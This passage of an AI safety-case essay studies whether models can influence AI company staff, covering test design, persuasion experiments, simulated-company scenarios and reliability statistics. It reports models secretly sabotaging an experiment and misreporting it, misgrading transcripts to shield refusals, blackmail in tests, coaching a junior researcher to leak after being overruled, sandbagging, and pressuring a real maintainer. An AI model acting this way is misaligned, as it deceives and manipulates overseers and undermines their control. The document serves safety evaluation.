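A company could reply that Lemoine was unusual and that technical experts generally judge models soundly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested a related kind of judgment for METR. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the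 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

These programmers judged the AI's code critically. They accepted less than 44% of it, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. They could also tell which tasks suited the AI better, since it did not slow them down where they predicted the largest gains. Yet they were wrong about whether it was saving them time overall. An employee might likewise catch many of a model's individual errors and still have too high an opinion of the model.

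Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning experts, some from leading AI companies and the rest from universities, to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. On average they predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and none predicted that it would slow the programmers down. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, so knowing how the models worked seems to have given the machine learning experts no advantage. The 38% average combines company employees with academics, and all of them were predicting other people's performance. Still, these predictions are some evidence that people in the field can share a mistaken view of what models do.

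The trial is only indirect evidence about susceptibility to influence. The models were not trying to mislead anyone, nobody had to decide whether to break a rule, and overestimating a coding tool is very different from handing over model weights. The estimate is also imprecise because the trial had only 16 programmers, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. The result still matters because a mistaken impression can last through weeks of use and then affect a safety decision. A manager who believes that agents save the team a fifth of its time will be more reluctant to restrict them.

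METR (2026) has since revised its view of how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2025 it began a second study with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but regards these data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

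The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too. METR therefore suspects that its estimates understate the true gain. Some programmers reported very large gains, but METR warns that such reports can be quite unreliable.

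A safety case should therefore not cite the 2025 trial to show that AI still slows experts down. The trial's more lasting result is that experts can be confident and wrong about a tool they use every day. The second study adds evidence of reliance: one participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. It is reasonable to prefer a useful tool, but someone who finds it painful to work without a model has a personal reason to accept its explanation for something odd, because the alternative may be losing access to it.

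### When testers notice something and the launch goes ahead

Expertise can also fail to protect a company even when its experts are right. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

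OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the new version. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each model before launch, were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company chose to rely on the positive data over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

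The episode partly supports the view that staff are harder to influence. People who knew the model well sensed a problem that the trial with ordinary users had not revealed. But their impressions were vague, while the opposing argument was backed by numbers. A safety case that relies on alert staff needs to show what happens after somebody says a model seems wrong, including who can delay a launch on that basis.

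It also shows that a model can affect a release decision without persuading anyone involved in making it. Users liked the update, and OpenAI counted their approval as evidence in its favour and acted on it. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was pursuing an aim, but a misaligned model that understood how the company made its decisions could try to please trial users to influence the decision in the same way.

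OpenAI has since promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. These promises address that particular failure, but they don't show how often testers' doubts turn out to be justified. A company that delayed a launch every time testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong would soon stop listening to them.

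### The general public as a starting rate

Two companies have published figures that a reviewer might use as a starting rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show possible signs of certain mental health problems or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values.

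| What the researchers looked for | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% | Users active in a given week |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.15% | Users active in a given week |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted view (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% | Conversations |
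| Signs that the user had actually acted against their own values (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.018% | Conversations |

All five figures are well below 1%, which fits the premise that very susceptible people are rare, but they can't be compared directly because OpenAI counted people and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If a thousand employees each had ten conversations with a model every working day, or about 2,500 a year, a rate of 0.018% per conversation would mean about 450 conversations a year in which an employee acted against their own values. Those conversations might involve 450 people or a dozen. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many people were behind the cases they found, because they analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons.

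The measurements are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that small changes in method could greatly change the figures, and that it has to accept some false positives to find the real cases. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to filter and rate the conversations, and think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low. A person who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

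Even perfect measurements would not show how many people would act for a model against an employer or the public. OpenAI's figures describe people's possible states of mind. A manic episode does not in itself make someone willing to harm others, and someone attached to ChatGPT may only want to keep talking to it. The actions that Sharma and colleagues describe were mostly personal. For example, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words more or less unchanged, and sometimes regretted it. They were pursuing their own goals, and there is no sign that Claude had any goals in the matter.

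The figures may also leave out the people who matter most to a safety case. An engineer deceived by a model about a change may not be distressed, attached or deluded, and so would not appear in any of OpenAI's categories.

Sharma and colleagues did find that fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The low rate for software development is partly a result of the method, so it is weak evidence that a company's engineers are safe. An initial filter removed purely technical use, and the rating scheme gave help with technical tasks the lowest score for distorted action. The study also covered Claude's consumer service, where few conversations would resemble an employee supervising agents inside the company.

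It also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this probably does apply to staff. If so, the most influenced employees may be among the most satisfied, and a company that waits for complaints will not hear from them.

### What a company can claim about its own staff

To compare staff with the public directly, researchers would have the same model press AI company employees and similar professionals elsewhere to do something against their employer's interest, and count how many in each group did it. Neither METR's trial nor the analyses of ChatGPT and Claude users did this. Anthropic's 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers asked them about their work. A company that claims its staff resist influence better than the public should produce such a comparison. Without one, its safety case should label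 the claim as an assumption and show how the conclusion changes if it is wrong.

In the meantime, a reviewer can reasonably judge staff's susceptibility separately for each kind of influence. Staff are probably harder than the public to deceive with crude falsehoods about what a model is or can do. But there is no good reason to assume they are better at spotting a false account of finished technical work, where they have the most reason to trust the model and often the least time to check. The Lemoine case is one reason to assume that staff are at least as susceptible as anyone else to a model's appeals on its own behalf, and another is that these companies probably attract people with strong views about AI. A company could learn more by surveying its employees anonymously about whether they would ever break a rule to protect a model, and what would lead them to do so.

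## Testing whether a model can influence staff, and what has happened so far

A survey records only what employees think they would do. To learn what a model can get people to do, a company has to let it try in a setting where its success would do no harm.

### Building the test

Dassanayake and colleagues outline a template for such a test. A participant works with an AI assistant on the kind of task staff do, such as debugging code, drawing a conclusion from a large pile of documents or planning research. The assistant also has a hidden goal, which it can reach only if the participant takes one particular action, such as revealing a password, running a command the assistant has no permission to run or making a decision. The test can stop as soon as the participant does so, so nothing has to leak or break.

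The action the model tries to get participants to take largely determines what the test measures. People will do something that looks harmless when asked, without being manipulated, but if the action is unthinkable, everyone will refuse and the model will look safe. Dassanayake and colleagues want an action with realistic consequences, or at least one that seems suspicious. For example, a participant might be investigating why a long experiment failed, under a policy that monitoring must stay on, while the assistant tries to get them to exempt one machine from monitoring. A tired engineer might do this, and it would help a misaligned model.

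Released models are usually trained to avoid manipulation, so evaluators have to get past that training. They can use a helpful-only model, train a model further to manipulate, or search for prompts that bring out the ability. If they do this badly, a low success rate reflects poor prompting rather than the model's ability.

A comparison group does the same task with the same model, but the model has no hidden goal. Some of these participants will still exempt the machine because they misread the policy or want to finish the task. If, hypothetically, 4% do so with the ordinary assistant and 11% with the one that is steering them, the steering accounts for about seven percentage points. Another group could work with a skilled human who has the same hidden goal, to compare the model's influence with that of a human deceiver.

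The main measure of success should be whether the participant took the action. Opinions are easier to measure, but someone can agree with an assistant and still do nothing. The evaluator should also record whether participants became suspicious and whether they reported it, because an employee who complies and tells the security team an hour later is much less dangerous than one who stays silent.

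Dassanayake and colleagues recommend separate tests for incentives, persuasion and deception, since each requires different skills. They also describe an easier, indirect approach of showing that a model lacks a skill needed for manipulation, such as planning over many steps or working out what another person believes. They consider this weaker evidence, because the model might find a way to manipulate people without that skill.

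### Whether paid participants can stand in for employees

Most evaluators would probably recruit paid participants from an online panel. These participants stand in for employees, so the result is useful only if they are susceptible enough to the model's influence.

For inability tests, Dassanayake and colleagues ask that the participant be representative of a typical employee. For tests of safeguards, they ask that the stand-ins be at least as susceptible as the most susceptible employee. If the model fails to influence these stand-ins, it should fail with everyone at the company. Inability arguments need this stricter condition too, because a model may have to win over only one well-placed person.

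Paid participants are easier to influence than staff in some ways, because they have no career to lose and usually know less about the systems in the scenario. They are also harder to influence in some ways, because they have used the assistant for an hour instead of months, and few hold the kind of belief about AI that motivated Blake Lemoine. They also know they are in a study. Dassanayake and colleagues note that people become less susceptible to manipulation when they know they are in a study of it, and ethics rules make it difficult to keep participants completely uninformed.

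The same panel could therefore be more susceptible than staff to a small bribe but less susceptible to an appeal on the model's behalf, so the condition has to hold separately for each kind of influence. It also concerns the most susceptible employee, and a panel's average is very little guide to how that person would act. If one employee in a thousand would help a model escape, a study of 200 people will probably not include anyone like that.

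A company can make participants more like its staff by choosing them for relevant traits. It could recruit engineers who already use the model all day, or people who say they would break a rule to protect an AI. It could run the study for several weeks to give trust time to develop. It could also make the harmful action easier than it would be at work, so that a refusal is more informative. Testing its own employees would remove the mismatch, but the most susceptible might decline to take part, and staff may not feel free to refuse their employer.

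Simulated people are cheaper than real participants, and an evaluator can instruct them to be trusting. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) warn in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that simulations based on language models are unrealistic and cannot reliably model what people believe. Even if a simulated engineer gives in more easily than a real one, the two may give in to different things.

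A company probably cannot show that any panel fully meets the condition, because it would have to know how susceptible its most susceptible employee is, which is what the test was meant to find out. For deception about technical work, a panel might come close if its members know less than staff do and have been given as much reason to trust the assistant. For appeals that depend on strong beliefs about AI, a general panel is not an adequate substitute for staff. The safety case should state which kinds of influence the panel covers and treat the rest as untested.

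### Threats, bribes and deliberate failure

An ethics board is unlikely to let a model threaten participants with their real secrets. Dassanayake and colleagues accept that tests of blackmail, bribery and coercion may not be feasible with human participants, and expect another AI system would have to play the target.

Evaluators could probably still test mild bribes, for instance by having the assistant offer a participant a few pounds to break a rule of the study, but small bribes are a poor proxy for large ones. To test threats, they could ask a participant to play an employee with a made-up secret, but the participant would have nothing to fear. It may be better to test only whether the model can find compromising information in a simulated mailbox and write a credible threat. If it can, the company can assume in its safety case that the threat would succeed, and rely on other safeguards.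 This assumption is pessimistic, but it avoids the need to frighten anyone.

A model that recognises a test may also fail it on purpose, since a poor result could spare it from new restrictions. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that this would itself be manipulation of the evaluators. They suggest varying the setting and the signs of monitoring, since a model may find it hard to hide an ability equally well everywhere. Another check is to add random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes performance worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted an effort to underperform. None of these checks gives complete assurance.

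The checks are expensive to run with human participants because every variation needs new people. An evaluator could run most variations on simulated people and repeat those with the most suspicious results with human participants.

### Experiments on persuading people

The experiment closest to office work is the human decision sabotage study in Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton and colleagues, 2024). Participants played employees of a fictional company who had to make a business decision based on more documents than they had time to read, with help from an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had instructions to steer them towards the wrong choice. The more aggressively an assistant did this, the more often participants chose wrongly, but the more suspicious they became. The models tested are long out of date, and a better one might mislead people without arousing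 as much suspicion. The study's design is still a good template because it measured participants' suspicion as well as how often the steering succeeded.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which it was, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI models in the policy discussions, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information, and they moved opinions about 13 points further than the neutral chat did.

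| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. No individual persuader had an estimated effect reliably above the AI's.

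The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

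An employee reading an agent's report on a day's work is in a similar position, facing dozens of claims that the agent wrote in seconds. The employee may have better ways to check them but may not have the time. A test of influence on staff should therefore let the model write as much as it does at work, since a length limit could hide most of the model's advantage.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extended to actions, although donating up to £1 to charity is a small and socially respectable act.

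When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation that leaves someone with a worse opinion of safety rules. It is less reassuring about staff who talk to the model every day, and it doesn't help if the harmful action takes only a minute, because someone could act before the effect fades.

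The participants also differed from employees in that they were volunteers talking to a stranger, and nobody asked them to break a rule or risk a job. AI still led humans by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. These results are good evidence that current models can argue better than skilled people in text, but weak evidence that an argument would be enough to make an engineer switch off a safeguard.

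Running such tests also creates a security problem, because transcripts labeled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of their transcripts private partly for this reason. A company should keep its own transcripts away from the models it is testing.

### Whether models try without being told to

The models in these experiments were told to persuade. Other researchers have measured how often models try to persuade, whether or not they succeed. Kowal and colleagues had one model argue for a claim, another play a doubtful user, and a third judge whether the first was trying to persuade. The 600 claims ranged from harmless to criminal. One category, undermining control, included the claim that the user should give the model full access to a system. Many models complied readily, and even the cautious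 Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

However, the models were following instructions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the paper behind this test, describes the undermining-control category as a test of what a model writes when explicitly prompted. A model that complies could help a malicious employee manipulate a colleague, but its compliance does not show that it would try to manipulate people without being asked.

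*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, without instructing it to persuade. The model still tried to persuade the simulated user on 25% of the topics about undermining control. The figure was 33% after further training on honest arguments about harmless topics, and 59% after training on an "evil" character's replies. For conspiracy theories, training on the harmless topics alone raised the figure from 23% to 59%.

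A company that trains an internal model to write more persuasively should therefore retest it afterwards, even if the training material was harmless. The percentages are of little use for a safety case because they come from one small, old model talking to a simulated user.

Counting all attempts at persuasion also doesn't separate harmful influence from good advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all everyday conversations, mostly appeals to logic and figures. An excellent assistant would also score close to 100%, because it gives reasons for its advice, such as when it argues for a more careful safety test. For a safety case, it is more useful to count how often a model pushes an employee towards something their instructions or the company's rules forbid.

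### Simulated AI companies

Researchers have also placed models in fictional companies to see how the models act when they disagree with a decision. In the best-known case, from 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of test runs. The engineer was fictional, so this rate doesn't measure how often a real engineer would give in.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. A score of zero may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

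Lynch and colleagues looked for newer failures, using a program called Petri to simulate the human coworkers and office software, and another model to sort the results. They ran each model 20 times for the scenarios described next. Because they searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, the rates do not show how often these failures would happen at work, or which company's models are safest.

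In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on another model, and the project lead overruled it. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It told the team in eight of those runs and interfered secretly in the other 11. In the main example, it reported that the run had gone normally. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but each interfered openly in two to 13 of its 20 runs.

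Open interference is a failure of obedience, but the team knows about it and can respond, whereas secret interference is much closer to influence over staff because they then make decisions based on a false account. In the main example, the team would have released a model believing it included the approved change, when the agent's interference had left the model effectively unchanged. The agent admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions about the run. It's encouraging that the questions worked, but a model better at lying might not have admitted it. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

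Models can also mislead staff by misgrading other models. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to grade 18 transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant". When told that this grade would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When told that the opposite grade would be penalised, it was wrong in 16.7%.

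A stricter definition of compliance reduced the 85.6% to 6.7%, though mostly because the model declined to give a grade. Under the original definition, four models from other companies gave wrong grades in 1.1% to 14.4% of attempts, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. Staff who run safety tests can see when a model refuses to grade, which is inconvenient, but a wrong grade looks like any other and could mislead someone who has never talked to the model that gave it.

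In the scenario most relevant to this risk, Claude Opus 4.5 worked under the name Atlas as an assistant to a safety team at a fictional Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the matter with the team and then with the chief executive, who had reviewed the evidence and told it that he would publish anyway. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) revealed that the chief executive was a simulated version of Dario Amodei.

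Atlas replied that it respected the decision. After the fictional launch, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared. Atlas then tried to contact outsiders directly, but the company's systems blocked it. Next, it identified Jenny, a junior researcher, as someone who might be willing to act. It gave her evidence and helped her word a public question that exposed the problem. Jenny was afraid of losing her job. Atlas told her several times that she did not have to do anything, but it also kept giving her reasons to act.

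Petri played Jenny, so her decision does not show that a real researcher would have done the same. Petri had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, which makes it more significant that Atlas arrived at this plan. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this kind of coaching because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. They did count the runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, and found nine out of 260. Opus 4.5 never did so in those runs, so counting only direct leaks would have missed the coaching that makes its case worrying.

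Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. His first point is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the claim that the model can behave this way, since one example is enough to show that.

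The case is also awkward because Atlas was right about the safety result. Many people would approve of what Jenny did, and a company should not assume that every whistleblower who consulted a model was influenced by it. But Lynch told the Bureau that he worried about who is accountable when an AI supplied much of the information that motivated a person. A model with a bad cause could approach a sympathetic colleague in the same way and might be just as convincing.

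### The software maintainer

In July 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test of hacking, not persuasion. The AI Security Institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempt on the maintainer was the most serious, and the institute knows of no real-world harm from any of them.

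The attempt to influence the maintainer was secret, and it failed when he or she refused to approve the code. It is valuable evidence because the target was a real person doing their own work, with no researcher to protect them and no reason to expect a test. But it involved only one person, and most of the 19 actions may not have been attempts to influence anyone, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The maintainer could also inspect the code instead of relying on the agent's account, a protection employees have only if they read what they approve.

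Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. That attack was public, but an agent with access to a company's internal chat could put similar pressure on a reviewer in front of colleagues.

### What a developer can still claim about inability

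An inability argument assumes that the model tries to cause harm, so the relevant evidence is what happens when a model does try. A developer can't support the argument by showing that a model rarely attempts persuasion or usually refuses to manipulate people. Those results belong in an argument about trustworthiness, and they may change with a new prompt or further training.

After the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a developer of a leading model can no longer assume that the model argues less well than a skilled human, at least in text. The indirect approach of arguing that newer models lack the necessary planning or understanding of people also looks unpromising, because Atlas worked out which colleague might act and adapted its plan when the company's systems blocked it.

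It is much less clear whether models can get real people to break rules that matter to them. The software maintainer refused, and the participants in Anthropic's 2024 study grew suspicious when the assistant pushed hard. A developer might still be able to show that its model cannot talk staff into an obviously forbidden act, such as sending the weights to a stranger.

It would be harder to show that the model cannot get a harmful change approved by describing it falsely, since the employee would have little reason to be suspicious. The safety case should therefore include a separate inability claim for each harmful action. If no test with suitable people supports a claim, the company should assume that the model can succeed, and the safety case should rely on safeguards instead.

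## Calculating the chance that a well-placed employee is influenced

A safety case requires an estimate of the chance that a model will influence at least one well-placed employee over a stated period. Simple probability is enough to calculate this from the rate at which the model influences participants in a test, but the calculation relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### From one person to the whole company

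Suppose n people are well placed to take some harmful action, such as copying the weights out of the company, and each has a chance p of doing so within a year if the model tries to make them. The expected number of influenced people per year is then n × p. If n is 200 and p is 0.1%, for example, the company should expect 0.2 influenced people a year, or one every five years.

For the public, the expected number of users who are both well placed and susceptible enough is the number of well-placed users times the share of them who are susceptible enough. If leverage and susceptibility are independent, that share is the same as among all users, and the total number of users doesn't affect the result. A product that gains a hundred million users without leverage therefore adds nothing to this risk.

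It also means a tiny rate can be misleading. In the invented example for public deployment, one user in a billion was both susceptible and well placed. A product with a billion users would have one such person, and only chance would keep the model from concentrating on that person.

If employees with more leverage are also more susceptible, n × p can still be used, but p has to be the probability for well-placed employees. An average for all staff would be too low, and the published rates for ChatGPT and Claude users do not measure p.

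A safety case will usually limit the chance that the model influences anyone. Each person resists with a chance of 1 − p. If people respond independently, all n of them resist with a chance of (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one influenced person is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 200 people at 0.1% each, this is 18%.

Colleagues probably don't respond independently. If either all 200 give in or none do, the chance of at least one influenced person is only 0.1%, but all 200 act if it happens. The expected number of influenced people is still 0.2, the same as if they responded independently. The chance of at least one influenced person can't exceed n × p, however people's responses are related, so a cautious safety case can use that simpler figure.

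### What the 0.1% threshold supports

The example standard from Dassanayake and colleagues is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no successes in k trials would be 0.999^k, which first falls below 1% at 4,603 trials. The standard applies to each task separately, so a set of ten tasks would need about 46,000 trials.

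Suppose a company runs the 4,603 trials for one task and the model never succeeds. The company could still have a serious problem. If each employee had a 0.1% chance of being influenced, an assumed staff of 2,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one influenced person, and the expected number would be two.

However, 0.1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 86% is the highest chance consistent with the test result at that level of confidence, not a forecast.

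Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address the same problem for safety-critical software, with software failures in place of successful manipulations. One of their starting points is a uniform prior, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before testing. With this prior, 4,602 clean trials justify 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will also be clean, 90% for the next 500 and 82% for the next 1,000. Extending the calculation to 2,000 employees gives 70%, or a 30% chance that at least one person is influenced, which is much lower than 86% but still high.

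Salako and Muhammad also consider a more cautious assessor, who will say only how likely the rate is to fall within each of three broad ranges. This assessor needs about 39,000 to 52,000 clean trials to support the same claims.

With the uniform prior, a single success by the model raises the number of trials needed for the claim about the next 46 uses from 4,602 to 9,229. A company might want to retrain the model after a success. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure (here, the model's success) in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

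These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If 4,603 participants faced only 46 different scenarios, about 100 in each, and everyone in a scenario responded alike, the study would amount to 46 independent trials and support a limit of about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Real participants would differ more than that, but trying the same weak trick on thousands of people still doesn't amount to thousands of independent trials.

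Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that an assessor who doubts that tests are independent, and who begins with too little confidence in a system, can become less confident as clean results accumulate, because a long clean run may only mean that the results are correlated. Varying the scenarios and the model's tactics is therefore probably worth more than adding participants to the same scenario.

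### Attempts and people

The 0.1% threshold is a chance per attempt, while the formula for a company uses a chance per person. The two are equal only if the model tries once with each employee. At 0.1% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a chance of 1% per person, and a hundred give 9.5%. If 200 people each face ten attempts, there are 2,000 attempts in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 86%.

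Attempts to influence the same person are not independent. Someone who has refused firmly may keep refusing, while someone else may give in through tiredness or growing trust. The cleanest solution is to have each participant work with the model for several weeks, without limiting its attempts, and count each participant once at the end as influenced or not. This gives the chance per person, but only for a period of that length.

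Failed attempts can also expose the model. Let a be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads someone to report it and the company to withdraw the model. If the model keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before the company stops it is:

a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × d)

If *a* is 0.1% and *d* is an assumed 5%, the chance of success is about 2%. If *d* is only 1%, the chance rises to about 9%. The number of employees is no longer in the formula because the company ends the whole campaign when it catches one attempt. To keep the chance of success below 1%, *d* has to be roughly a hundred times *a*.

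This is a control argument. It works well for bribes and threats, which an employee would recognise, but much less well for false accounts of technical work, because an engineer who spots a false statement may take it for an ordinary mistake, correct it and carry on.

### How small the chance per person must be

If a company wants at most a 1% chance that the model influences any of 200 people with access to weights, each person's chance must be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 92,000 clean trials. The table gives other combinations, assuming that people respond independently.

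| Assumed chance per person | Clean trials needed for 99% confidence that the chance is no higher | At least one influenced among 20 people (assumed) | Among 200 (assumed) | Among 2,000 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 92,102 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Testing on this scale is normal for some machines. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessment of the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. A computer can generate those demands, but each test of influence needs a person.

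A large AI company might be able to afford 92,000 short trials with online participants, since the four persuasion experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in 2026 already involved 18,978 conversations, about a fifth as many. It would be much harder to find 92,000 engineers who resemble the company's staff and have each of them work with the model for weeks.

Testing is not a feasible way to verify a stricter target, such as the one-in-a-million yearly limit that Dassanayake and colleagues use as an example. If the only barrier were the need to influence one of 200 people, each person's chance of being influenced would have to be about five in a billion, and showing this would take over 900 million clean trials. A company with such a target has to rely on several barriers and support each with its own evidence.

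### When a few people carry most of the risk

People differ in susceptibility, so p should really be a different number for each person. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula for a related problem, in which a model answers safely in a small test but gives a dangerous answer somewhere among billions of queries. To find the chance of at least one dangerous answer, they multiply together each query's chance of a safe answer and subtract the result from one. Applied to staff, the formula is:

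1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues find that most of the risk often comes from the few riskiest queries. The same could easily be true of people. Suppose that 199 of 200 employees each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being influenced, and the remaining employee has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them is influenced is 5.2%, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Yet a study of 1,000 participants from a similar population would find no one influenced 77% of the time.

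Using the true average of 0.026% for everybody would give almost the same total, 5.1%, so the formula that assumes equal chances adds little error if the average is right. But the average is hard to measure, because it depends so much on people whom a study will probably miss.

Jones and colleagues partly solve this problem for queries by measuring how often each query produces a dangerous answer and extrapolating from the ten highest rates. In their tests of misuse, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An evaluator can't use this method directly on people, because they remember earlier attempts. But the evaluator could record how close each participant came to complying, for example by opening the monitoring settings and then stopping, and examine the closest cases. This would give some warning before anyone complied.

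### What a second approver adds

Under a two-person rule, the model has to influence two people. If each has an assumed 1% chance of being influenced, and these chances are independent, the chance that both are influenced is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This is a hundred times lower than the chance for one person, but the reduction depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

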